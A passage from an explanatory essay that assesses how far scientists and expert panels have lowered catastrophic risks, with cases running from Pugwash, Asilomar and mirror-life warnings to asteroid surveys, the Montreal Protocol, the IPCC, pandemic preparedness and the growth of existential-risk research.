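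Rani nevertheless calls the treaty a "big win" for Track II diplomacy. One reader objected that this seems inconsistent with a 50% chance that the scientists made no difference. Another pointed out that a case chosen because it is a famous success cannot show how often such talks succeed. Rani replied that the aim was to learn how much the best cases can achieve, and conceded that the treaty was something of a side issue in slowing the arms race. The limits on offensive missiles that the two countries agreed to at the same time probably mattered more, and Pugwash had little to do with them.

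Even a modest share of the credit might meet Rees's standard. Beard and Bronson cite a 2013 estimate that the chance of a nuclear war between 1945 and 2011 was 61%. That is about 1.4% a year if the risk was constant. A group that cut this risk by one ten-thousandth for a single year would have lowered the chance of nuclear war by slightly more than one in a million. The 61% figure is very uncertain, and most nuclear wars would not end humanity, but a group would not need much influence on a useful treaty to achieve a reduction of that size.

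Pugwash was also cheap. Its American branch estimated in 1963 that it needed $50,000 a year, roughly $400,000 in 2019 money, and in most years it ran on about half that. Karnofsky, who was then running the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, was impressed by this but doubted that a comparable group would be so short of money today. If he is right, a donor looking for a similar group to support may find that others have already funded it.

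### Non-proliferation and biological weapons

British Pugwash's *What is Pugwash?* also claims that Pugwash contributed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, as do Beard and Bronson. Proliferation has been slower than people expected. Kennedy thought there might be 25 nuclear states by the end of the 1970s, but only ten countries have ever built the weapons, and one of them, South Africa, gave them up. However, the nuclear powers had an obvious interest in limiting the number of nuclear states, and Ireland had been promoting an agreement at the United Nations since 1958. Evangelista's archival work draws attention to Pugwash's part in the ABM Treaty and in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. There seems to be no evidence as good for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Pugwash's role in it is best regarded as background work of unknown value.

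Scientists had a more specific link to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Pugwash set up a study group on biological weapons in 1964, when few other people were discussing with Soviet scientists how to control them. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who took part in Pugwash and knew Kissinger, also argued in Washington against the weapons. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, which opened the way to the convention. Here too, the government had another good reason for its decision, because American officials saw little military use for germs in a country that already had nuclear weapons.

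The convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme after signing it. Beard and Bronson credit the American-funded Nunn–Lugar programme, set up as the Soviet Union collapsed, with helping to wind down the Soviet programme. A group that helped to write the convention could therefore claim to have established a norm and persuaded some countries to disarm, but the Soviet programme, the largest in the world, continued for nearly twenty years despite the convention.

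### Nuclear winter

Scientists discovered the danger of nuclear winter themselves, whereas in the earlier cases they had mostly proposed remedies for a danger that everyone already recognised. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published a model in *Science* of what a nuclear war would do to the climate. From a list of targets, they estimated how much smoke and dust the explosions and fires would put into the air, how much sunlight would get through, and what the temperature on the ground would be as a result. In many of their scenarios for a war of several thousand megatons, light fell to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures dropped to between −15°C and −25°C.

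The idea of a nuclear winter was more plausible because Luis and Walter Alvarez had proposed in 1980 that dust from an asteroid impact killed the dinosaurs in much the same way, by blocking sunlight. But the nuclear winter model was crude even for its time. It treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds, seasons or coastlines, so it could not show how warmth from the oceans would reach the land. In 1986 the climate scientists Stanley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found much milder cooling, which people began to call "nuclear autumn". They still thought it could ruin harvests.

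When Iraqi troops set fire to Kuwait's oil wells in 1991, Sagan warned that the smoke might disrupt agriculture across much of South Asia. The smoke darkened the sky over the Gulf, but little of it rose high enough to spread, and the disruption did not happen. The episode showed how much the effects of smoke depend on the height it reaches, because rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere. It did not refute nuclear winter, since oil-well fires differ from city fires. Modellers still disagree about how high the smoke from burning cities would rise and how much of a modern city would burn.

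Beard and Bronson suggest that scientific concern about existential risk may have "most directly influenced global policy" in the case of nuclear winter. They say that publicity about nuclear winter stirred up opposition to President Reagan's missile defence plan, inspired a Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests in 1985 and helped keep arms negotiations going. Their most striking evidence is that Gorbachev told Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been "a major influence on ending proliferation".

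Gorbachev's remark is weak evidence for such a large claim. Sagan had campaigned on several nuclear issues, so Gorbachev may not have meant the climate model in particular, and he had good reason to flatter an American scientist who wanted disarmament. He also had other motives for ending the arms race, including a failing economy. He credited Pugwash with shaping his views too, and Rubinson, according to Karnofsky's summary of his review, credits the antinuclear movement as a whole. These claims are compatible, but it would be a mistake to credit Sagan, Pugwash and the movement each with the whole of Gorbachev's change of policy. The scientists did bring a new hazard to the attention of the public and politicians, but it is unknown how much this changed any treaty.

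### The UN panel on nuclear war

The United Nations last studied the effects of nuclear war in 1988. In December 2024 the General Assembly set up an independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War, which will examine effects on climate, health, farming and the economy from the first days to several decades later. The UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* lists 21 experts, whom the Secretary-General chose from government nominations and a public call. Their report is due in 2027.

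The resolution passed in committee with 144 votes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *UN Committee Advances Study of Nuclear War Effects Without US Support* (2024). France, Russia and the United Kingdom, all nuclear-armed, voted against it, and the United States abstained. China voted in favour, as Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* reports. Nakamitsu wants decision-makers to understand the consequences fully before they act, and the people who most need to read the report include those who opposed the study.

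The panel's independence could make its report more persuasive than another paper from one of the rival modelling teams, provided that its members are seen to have started with open minds. This makes a remark by Masao Tomonaga worrying. He is a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, and the panel chose him as a deputy chair at its first meeting in September 2025. The Nation Thailand's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025) quotes his hope of showing that "a nuclear war would annihilate the human race". The panel's job includes finding out whether this is true, and according to ÓhÉigeartaigh's review, direct extinction is unlikely. Nakamitsu says the aim is not to be alarmist.

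Others are preparing to use the panel's findings. Participants at a consultation in April 2026 suggested that the findings could help with risk reduction and future disarmament talks, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026). Pugwash held a workshop in Stockholm in June and followed it in November with *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a collection of papers meant to help bring the science to policymakers. The panel is still assessing how severe the hazard is, and it is too early to look for any effect on policy.

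### Asilomar

Biologists had an advantage over the atomic scientists because they could stop the work themselves. In the early 1970s they learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents into a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. A colleague objected that the bacteria might escape and spread, and Berg postponed the experiment.

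In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists, several of them leaders in the field, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until they understood the hazards better. The two main kinds involved giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The signatories argued only that nobody could yet rule out a danger, although none had been shown.

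About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume paused experiments with recombinant DNA. They agreed that the strictness of the precautions should match the estimated risk of the experiment, and their published statement set out four levels of precaution.

| Estimated risk | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
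| Minimal | Hazards well understood and expected to be very small | Ordinary good laboratory practice |
| Low | New organisms, but no reason to expect more disease or ecological change | Restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that might create airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Some probability of an organism that could cause disease or ecological disruption | Laboratories that keep air flowing inwards, plus weakened host organisms |
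| High | Possible severe harm to staff or the public | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste, plus weakened hosts |

They also judged that some experiments were too dangerous to do at all with the precautions then available.

The most original precaution, proposed by the biologist Sydney Brenner and others, was to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, since walls and filters can fail and people make mistakes. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the Asilomar principles into rules, which required for some experiments that no more than one in 100 million of the modified bacteria survive in natural conditions. If the physical and biological barriers fail independently, their chances of failure multiply. For example, if the chance of an escape were 1 in 1,000 and the chance that the escaped bacteria would survive were also 1 in 1,000, the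 chance of both would be one in a million.

The organisers kept biological weapons, the genetic modification of people and most wider ethical questions off the agenda, partly because they had less than four days. The omission of weapons looks worse in hindsight, because Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly building an organisation to apply the new genetics to weapons. Journalists were present, but the public had little say. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private, and in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its own hearings on whether to allow the work at Harvard.

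Nobody is known to have broken the 1974 pause. It held partly because it was short, few laboratories could do the experiments, and the people asking for it were giving up their own work. Public agencies paid for most of the research and could refuse to fund anyone who ignored the rules. Many scientists also feared that Congress would regulate them if they did not regulate themselves. Companies had hardly begun to take an interest, and once they did, restraint became harder. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to copy the gene for insulin, used a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, and then destroyed the results.

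There is therefore strong evidence that Asilomar changed what laboratories did, but it is less clear whether it made anyone safer. The NIH began to relax its rules within a few years, as experience suggested that most of the experiments were much less dangerous than people had feared. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that, as far as anyone knew, none of the countless experiments since had harmed public health. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think that the whole effort had been a mistake. That is too harsh, because the scientists could not have known the answer in advance and the delay was brief. But most of the fall in the estimated probability of harm came from learning that the hazard was small, and relatively little from containing it. Much the same was true of the safety reviews of particle colliders.

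### Viruses and the limits of self-restraint

The next big dispute was harder to settle because the researchers were looking for the dangerous result. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had made versions of bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza in much the same way as people. They wanted to know whether the virus could evolve this ability in nature. Critics feared an accident, and they also feared that others might copy the work. The second concern is an example of an information hazard, meaning harm that comes from spreading true information.

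At first the response resembled Asilomar. An American advisory board asked the teams to leave out details, and in January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause, which they extended to about a year. But the board then reversed its position and voted 12 to 6 for publishing a revised version of Fouchier's paper, and both papers came out in full. The experiments resumed in 2013 without agreement on whether they should be done.

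The two sides could not agree even roughly on the size of the risk. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had between a 0.01% and a 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Even the lower figure is a hundred times Rees's one in a million. Fouchier replied that, with the precautions in his own laboratory, the risk was many orders of magnitude lower. At Asilomar, by contrast, scientists who disagreed about the risk could compromise by adding another layer of containment and reviewing the rules later.

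Governments gradually took over the oversight of risky research on pathogens. The United States stopped funding certain experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses in October 2014, and began to allow them again in December 2017 under a new system of review. A group of scientists including Lipsitch had called for such a halt in July 2014, but that same summer American government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. Those accidents probably influenced officials at least as much as the petition did. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another funding pause, after years of argument about whether Covid-19 had come from a laboratory. Expert groups supplied much of the analysis behind these policies, but events had more influence on when they were adopted.

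### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which did not yet exist but would be built from mirror images of life's usual molecules. Chemists can already make some of these molecules, which are promising as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. A whole mirror bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, as well as the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. The scientists thought that creating one was at least a decade away, and concluded that nobody should do it unless compelling new evidence showed that it would be safe.

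This request was bolder than the one in 1974. Berg and his colleagues had asked for a pause while they worked out how to do the experiments safely, whereas the 2024 group doubted that any containment would be good enough. But the 2024 request was also easier to accept, because nobody had a mirror bacterium or a product that depended on one. The group said work on mirror molecules for medicine should continue.

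After the paper, they held further discussions at a meeting for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary in February 2025, and then at conferences in Paris and Manchester. Most of the debate has been about which research to restrict, since some of the components needed for a mirror cell are also useful to chemists who don't want to build one. By January 2026, mirror life had entered discussion of the Doomsday Clock, and the headline of Live Science's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks 4 seconds closer to midnight* (2026) listed it with unregulated AI among the threats to humanity.

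None of this binds a laboratory that disagrees, and it may be decades before anyone can tell whether the warning was necessary. Its clearest effect so far has been on the people who issued it. Kate Adamala, a University of Minnesota biologist and one of the lead authors, had been working towards a mirror cell but stopped after discussing the risks with colleagues.

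## Where has expert work measurably lowered a natural or environmental risk?

We can compare the danger before and after experts began their work for two hazards, asteroid impacts and ozone loss, because astronomers can count asteroids and chemists can measure the gases that destroy ozone. Climate change is just as measurable, but the results have been more disappointing. Nobody can count the wars that Pugwash prevented or the outbreaks that the Asilomar rules prevented. Countries were scored on their readiness for a pandemic just before Covid-19, but the scores were a poor predictor of what happened.

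### The search for large asteroids

In the early 1990s astronomers were finding only a few near-Earth asteroids a month. Congress asked NASA to look for ways to find them faster, and NASA responded with *The Spaceguard Survey* (1992). It estimated that a nearly complete census of the large asteroids would take several centuries at the existing rate, but about 25 years with a dedicated network of telescopes. *An international program to protect the earth from impact catastrophe* describes the planned network as six telescopes with apertures of 2 to 3 metres.

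The NASA workshop that produced the report concentrated on objects more than 1 km across, which its members thought posed the greatest risk. Looking for them early makes sense because their orbits are predictable. An asteroid that will hit the Earth typically passes fairly close hundreds of times first, so whoever finds it should have decades to act. A new comet from the outer solar system would give much less warning.

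In August 1994 a committee of the House of Representatives asked NASA to catalogue all near-Earth objects over 1 km within ten years. The scientists' report had been available for two years, but the request probably also owed something to the pieces of a comet that had hit Jupiter weeks earlier and left dark marks about the size of the Earth. NASA opened a programme office in 1998 and aimed to find 90% of the objects by the end of 2008. It was close to that goal by 2009, according to the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), and in 2011 NASA announced that it had passed the goal.

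The search was also cheap. In the 1990s *Searching for NEAs from Earth or Space* forecast a cost of about $100 million, but the search had cost only $71 million by 2012, according to the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). By July 2014 NASA had found about 95% of the objects over 1 km, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014). The inspector general nevertheless criticised NASA's management of the work. One executive was overseeing 64 grants, purchase orders and contracts, and NASA had recently awarded $6.5 million to a search programme whose ability to detect asteroids had declined steeply.

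Astronomers estimate the total number of large asteroids, and so the percentage found, partly from how often their telescopes pick up objects that are already in the catalogue. If 95 out of every 100 large asteroids that a telescope sees are already catalogued, about 5% are probably still missing. This model assumes that the missing ones are about as easy to see as the rest, so the remaining uncertainty is mostly about whether the model is right.

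Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, uses estimates from Ord's *The Precipice* to compare the risk of an asteroid impact before and after detection efforts. The estimated chance of an impact within a century fell from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 120,000 for asteroids between 1 and 10 km across. For those of 10 km or more, about the size of the one often blamed for the extinction of the dinosaurs, it fell from 1 in 1.5 million to 1 in 150 million.

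NASA estimated in 1992 that an impact in the smaller range could kill a quarter of humanity, which Newberry takes to be 1.9 billion people. On these figures, the expected toll was about 3,800 deaths a year before the search and about 160 a year after it. The charity evaluator GiveWell reports similar official estimates of the remaining risk, with 150 deaths a year in a 2003 NASA report and 91 in a 2010 National Research Council report. The figure for before the search is less certain. According to the inspector general's report, an object over 1 km hits the Earth about once in a million years, or 1 in 10,000 per century, which is half the chance Newberry uses.

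### What is the use of finding nothing?

The surveys lowered the estimated danger from 1–10 km asteroids by about 190 in a million without moving any asteroids. Checking Bostrom's cave and finding no lion would likewise lower the estimated danger of going in.

The surveys also gave some protection, even though they found nothing, because beforehand there was a 1-in-5,000 chance that they would find an asteroid on its way, with time to act. Newberry assumes that action would have had at least a 1-in-20 chance of averting the damage. If so, the decision to search lowered the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. That is ten times Rees's one in a million, but only about a twentieth of the fall in the estimate. The fall in the estimate is the right figure for deciding how much to worry about asteroids now, but the 1 in 100,000 is better for judging what the money achieved. That figure would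 be zero if nothing could be done about an approaching asteroid.

In September 2022 NASA made the first attempt to move an asteroid. Its Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 160 metres across that orbits a larger one. The collision shortened each orbit, which had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, by about half an hour. NASA would have counted a change of 73 seconds as a success. Debris flying off the surface added to the push.

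A small push is enough to deflect an asteroid if it comes early. Changing an asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second shifts its position by at least 3,000 km over ten years, and by about the radius of the Earth over twenty. But a 10 km asteroid would have about 250,000 times the mass of Dimorphos, the asteroid DART hit, if it had the same density. DART is good evidence that we could deflect a small asteroid with enough warning, but it provides very little evidence about the largest ones. For those, bunkers and food stockpiles might matter as much as spacecraft.

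The warning system was tested publicly in early 2025. On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile had detected the asteroid 2024 YR4, two days after its closest approach to Earth. The asteroid was about 60 metres across, large enough to devastate a city. By late January, the estimated chance of an impact in December 2032 had passed 1%, the threshold at which the International Asteroid Warning Network issues a notification. The estimate reached about 3% on 18 February, then fell to almost zero within a week.

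The estimated probability of impact rose from 1% to 3% because astronomers had narrowed down the asteroid's path, not because anyone had made a mistake or the asteroid had become more dangerous. The calculation normally behaves this way. At first astronomers know only that the asteroid will pass somewhere within a long strip of space, and the Earth takes up a small part of it. Further observations shorten the strip. While the Earth is still inside the strip, it takes up more of what remains, so the probability rises. In most cases the strip eventually shrinks past the Earth and the probability drops to zero.

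### Fourteen cents a life

Greaves and MacAskill use the asteroid survey to argue for a strong form of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, largely because so many people could live in it. Thorstad, who criticizes such calculations, quotes their estimate of the cost as fourteen cents per expected life saved. The estimate covers only asteroids at least 10 km across and uses five inputs.

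| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost of the survey by 2012 | $71 million |
| Chance of a 10 km impact within a century | 1 in 1.5 million |
| Chance that such an impact would cause human extinction | 1% |
| Share of that extinction risk removed by early warning | 5% |
| Expected number of future people | 10^18, their "low" estimate |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives a reduction in extinction risk of 1 in 3 billion. With 10^18 future people at stake, that is about 330 million lives, at 21 cents each. Greaves and MacAskill round this to 500 lives per $100, or 20 cents each. Replacing the second input with 1 in a million, the rate in the inspector general's report (one such impact every 100 million years), gives fourteen cents. Thorstad doesn't show the working, so that figure may have come from somewhere else.

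The difference between fourteen cents and twenty hardly matters, because the number of future people can change the answer far more. If humanity stays on Earth for a million years with 10 billion people per century, there will be 10^14 future people, and the cost rises to about $2,000 per life. That is still half the $4,000 that Greaves and MacAskill give for saving a life with bednets against malaria. Their preferred estimate is 10^24 people, mainly because they allow some chance that humanity will settle other solar systems. At that number, $100 saves 500 million lives. The 1% and the 5% are not measurements either, and Newberry calls the 5% a placeholder.

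Some people object to counting future lives at all. Newberry also makes a calculation without them, for the 1–10 km asteroids:

$600 million ÷ (1/5,000 × 1/20 × 1.9 billion) = about $31,600 per life

The $600 million includes years of later spending, when NASA was mostly looking for smaller objects. If we use the $71 million it had spent by 2012, the cost falls to about $3,700 per life, close to that of bednets. Newberry warns that the early figure may leave out some costs, so the true cost per life is probably somewhere in between. Both estimates are a tiny fraction of the value of a statistical life, which is the average amount a government will spend on safety to prevent one death. In the United States, that is about $9 million. The search for large asteroids was therefore very good value for people alive today, even without the fourteen-cent figure.

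A group can do its job almost perfectly and still fail Rees's standard if it works on a minor risk. By the same numbers, the survey beat his threshold of one in a million by a factor of ten if "catastrophe" means the death of a quarter of humanity, but fell short by a factor of 3,000 if it means extinction. Even a perfect defence against 10 km asteroids would have fallen short on extinction by a factor of 150, because the risk was so small to begin with.

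Further searching for large asteroids would be much worse value. Newberry estimates that finding the remaining ones might cost $1.2 billion, or about $75,000 per life, but this assumes that finding them removes the whole risk. If we keep the 5% chance of averting an impact, the cost is $1.5 million per life. The gap is even larger for extinction. Newberry gets just under $1,800 per life with 10^14 future people, while Greaves and MacAskill, who keep both the 1% and the 5%, get more than $3 million from the same remaining risk and budget.

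Attention then turned to smaller asteroids. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of those over 140 metres by 2020, but NASA had found only about 10% by 2014 and missed the deadline by a wide margin. These asteroids couldn't end civilisation, but there are many more of them, and one could still kill millions of people, according to a Darden School of Business article on work by the decision scientist Palley and colleagues. Chapman (2004) expected bodies of 70 to 600 metres to account for nearly half of the hazard remaining after the first survey was complete.

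### Ozone: panels with a treaty to serve

Unlike asteroid discoveries, the evidence against chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could lose companies money. CFCs were used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam all over the world, and their manufacturers disputed the evidence for years. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom could then destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields life from most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about a third.

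Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had agreed on what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica. The first version only required countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. But it also required governments to review the limits at least every four years, using assessments from panels of experts. There are now three panels, covering the science of ozone, the effects of ultraviolet light, and technology and economics.

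The technology panel is the most unusual, because it includes engineers from the industries that used the chemicals. Politicians needed these engineers to tell them whether a factory could clean circuit boards without CFCs, and by what year. Companies found it harder to claim this was impossible when people from their own trade had said otherwise. The treaty also let governments tighten the limits on chemicals already listed without ratifying the changes. In 1990 they agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 the developed countries moved their deadline up to 1996. A fund helped poorer countries pay for the change.

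In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues published a model of what would have happened to the ozone layer without the Montreal Protocol. They assumed that emissions of ozone-destroying gases grew by 3% a year and simulated the chemistry and winds of the stratosphere. Compared with 1980, the simulated world had lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and two-thirds by 2065. Midday summer sun in a city such as Washington would then have burned skin in about five minutes. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty and its amendments will prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

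The simulation's weak point is its 3% growth rate. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and many countries would surely have done more as the ozone disappeared and skin cancers increased. The treaty's effect was therefore smaller than the difference between the real world and the simulated one, but it was probably still very large, because CFCs last for decades and a late response would have left a lot of chlorine in the air.

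Measurements since then leave little doubt that the treaty is working. Chlorine in the stratosphere has been falling since the 1990s, and in its 2022 assessment the scientific panel projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. Monitoring has also revealed cheating. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

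The panels' contribution to this is harder to judge, because substitutes turned out to be affordable and large chemical companies had reason to welcome a treaty that also bound their competitors. But without atmospheric chemists, nobody would have connected spray cans with skin cancer. The panels then made it possible to turn a modest first agreement into a near-total ban within five years.

### Climate: a panel without a remedy

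Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, a year after the Montreal Protocol. Every five to seven years, hundreds of mostly unpaid scientists review the published research, and government delegates approve the summary line by line, which makes the conclusions hard for any government to disown. The IPCC does no original research, does not check whether countries keep their promises, and does not recommend policies. It has no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's schedule for ozone-depleting chemicals, under which a finding about a chemical could quickly lead to a binding date for phasing it out.

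The IPCC's slow, consensual method probably suits the most likely outcomes better than the worst ones. In 2021 Florian Jehn, Luke Kemp and colleagues compared how often IPCC reports mentioned different amounts of warming with how likely each amount was. Warming of 3°C or more was under-represented relative to its probability. In a later paper they found that the emphasis had shifted further towards low temperatures over time. One reason is that governments adopted targets of 1.5°C and 2°C in Paris in 2015 and then asked the IPCC what these would involve. Counting mentions is a crude measure, since one careful chapter on extreme warming may be more useful than a hundred passing references, but the gap is in the direction one would expect.

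In August 2022 Kemp, who worked at CSER, and ten co-authors published "Climate Endgame" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They argued that climate change could conceivably lead to the collapse of societies or even human extinction, and that researchers had hardly studied how this might happen. They worried less about heat alone than about chains of events, such as crop failures that lead to war between countries already weakened by debt or disease. They therefore wanted to divide risk into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response, as researchers on ordinary disasters do. Jehn and colleagues describe this as a reaction against assessing each threat separately. Kemp and his co-authors also called for an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change.

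Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal that catastrophic risks should be neither understated nor overstated. In their view, scientists had, if anything, paid too much attention to extremes, because thousands of studies had used a scenario with implausibly high emissions. Kemp's group answered that very high warming doesn't require very high emissions.

Both sides have a point, and they disagree less than the titles suggest, because a scenario can be too unlikely to serve as the default and still be worth investigating. Coal use has not grown as the worst scenarios assumed, and the UN Environment Programme now expects about 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, compared with 3–3.5°C a decade ago. But the climate's sensitivity is still uncertain. The IPCC's best estimate is that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the world by 3°C,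 with up to a 5% chance that the warming would exceed 5°C. The United States spent $71 million on looking for asteroids with a 1-in-5,000 chance of hitting Earth. By that standard, a 5% chance of extreme sensitivity deserves a lot of study, even if it would not necessarily end in catastrophe.

The IPCC has moved slightly in the direction Kemp's group wanted. The outline governments approved in 2025 for its next report on physical science includes a chapter on abrupt changes and unlikely but severe outcomes. The previous report also discussed such outcomes, though, so "Climate Endgame" may have had no influence on the change.

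The falling price of solar panels, wind turbines and batteries is probably the largest cause of lower emissions. IPCC reports gave governments a reason to subsidise these technologies when they were expensive, so the panel deserves some of the credit, but no one has worked out how much. The effort put into reducing a hazard still bears little relation to its size. Scientific American's *Competing Catastrophes* compared the National Research Council's figure of 91 expected deaths a year from asteroids with a World Health Organization estimate of 150,000 from climate change.

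### Pandemics: a correct warning that changed little

The World Bank and the World Health Organization set up the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board in 2018. The Board published its first annual report in September 2019, three months before the first known cases of Covid-19 appeared in Wuhan. It warned of a fast-moving respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world economy. It blamed "a cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments spend money during an outbreak and forget about the threat afterwards.

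Three months was too short for the report to make a difference, so it would be unfair to judge the board by what followed. But others had said much the same for years. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, an international commission organised by the US National Academy of Medicine recommended in 2016 that the world spend an extra $4.5 billion a year on preparing for pandemics. In the same year, a British government exercise simulating an influenza pandemic found that the country's plans could not cope with a severe one. Governments already knew about the hazard and had expert advice on how to prepare for it, but they mostly did not act on that advice.

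Experts were also less sure than they seemed about what good preparation looked like. In October 2019, the first Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second, but both had more deaths per person than most other rich countries in the first year of the pandemic.

Researchers writing in *The Lancet* in 2022 compared COVID-19 outcomes in 177 countries up to September 2021. After adjusting for factors such as age, they found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Countries whose citizens trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. This may be because people who trust each other are more willing to follow rules, but a study of this kind cannot fully separate the effects of trust from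 those of the many other factors associated with it.

A 2023 study in *BMJ Global Health* found more support for the index. It used excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number expected in normal times, because poorer countries had failed to record many Covid deaths. It also adjusted for age, since the virus was far more dangerous to old people and rich countries have more of them. With both corrections, better-prepared countries tended to have lower mortality, though the United States remained a clear exception. The scores probably measured something useful, but they could not predict whether a government would use its laboratories and plans.

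Earlier research on coronaviruses clearly helped against Covid. After the outbreaks of SARS in 2003 and MERS in 2012, researchers learned how to hold the coronavirus spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. Several Covid vaccines used this method, and the first were ready within a year. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that vaccination had prevented 14.4 million Covid deaths in its first year, or nearly 20 million when they used excess deaths. The scientists did not have to persuade a government to change its habits for their work to be useful, although governments and companies still had to pay for the vaccines.

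### Four hazards compared

The ozone and asteroid experts had easier problems than the others, which explains some of the difference in results. The costs in the table are rough and cover different things, so only their rough sizes can be compared.

| Hazard | How well experts understood it | Cost of the remedy | Who had the power to act | Could anyone measure progress? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroids | Very well: orbits are predictable, though the death toll from an impact is a guess | $71 million for the first survey; deflection would cost far more | NASA, once Congress had asked | Yes, as the share of objects found |
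| Ozone loss | Well enough by 1987, and very well soon afterwards | Billions of dollars over decades, with affordable substitutes | Governments, and a small number of chemical companies | Yes, from chlorine and ozone in the atmosphere |
| Climate change | Well for average warming, poorly for the worst cases | Trillions of dollars of investment, some of which pays for itself | Every large economy, and billions of consumers | Yes for emissions and temperature, hardly at all for the risk of collapse |
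| Pandemics | Well as a general threat; nobody could predict the pathogen or the date | About $4.5 billion a year, by the 2016 estimate | National governments, each responsible for its own response | Only partly, because readiness scores missed how governments would behave |

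## What have the research centres founded since 2000 produced and changed?

The centres founded since 2000 to study extreme risks have no single figure for their progress, as NASA had with the share of large asteroids found. They therefore mostly report publications, conferences and meetings with officials, of which publications are the easiest to count.

### How large the field is

In July 2024 Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for documents that mentioned "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437. The number published each year rose from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023.

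Some of the documents had nothing to do with the fate of humanity, because people also write about existential risks to a patient or an industry. The team sorted them by comparing their reference lists, on the assumption that two papers that cite the same works probably have similar subjects. An obscure reference in common counted for more than a famous one. Software grouped the documents into clusters, and the team discarded any cluster that most of its members judged irrelevant. This left 1,105 documents in ten clusters:

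- the foundations of the field
- AI
- climate change
- governance
- pandemics
- transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits
- food security and resilience
- risk management
- reasoning about risk
- emerging biotechnology

About half of the original documents shared too few references with the rest for the software to place them, so the team looked through those by hand.

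Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contribute about 60% of the publications. Judging by first names, around three-quarters of the authors are men, as are all ten of the most prolific. The two who have published most are Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and David Denkenberger of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a group that studies how to feed people if smoke or dust blocks the sun. Jehn works at the same alliance and three of his co-authors work at CSER, so researchers in the field produced these figures about it.

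The count misses a lot of relevant work. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own because its specialists rarely use the field's vocabulary, although scientists have studied it for longer than almost any other hazard on the list. Asteroids and ecosystem collapse are also largely missing. Much of the technical research on AI safety appears only on internet forums, which OpenAlex does not cover. One of Jehn's own papers, on growing seaweed for food after a nuclear war, is absent because it mentions neither search term. The figure of 150 a year is therefore a poor measure of how much people know about these hazards, though it is a fair measure of how fast the label has spread.

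### CSER's results, one by one

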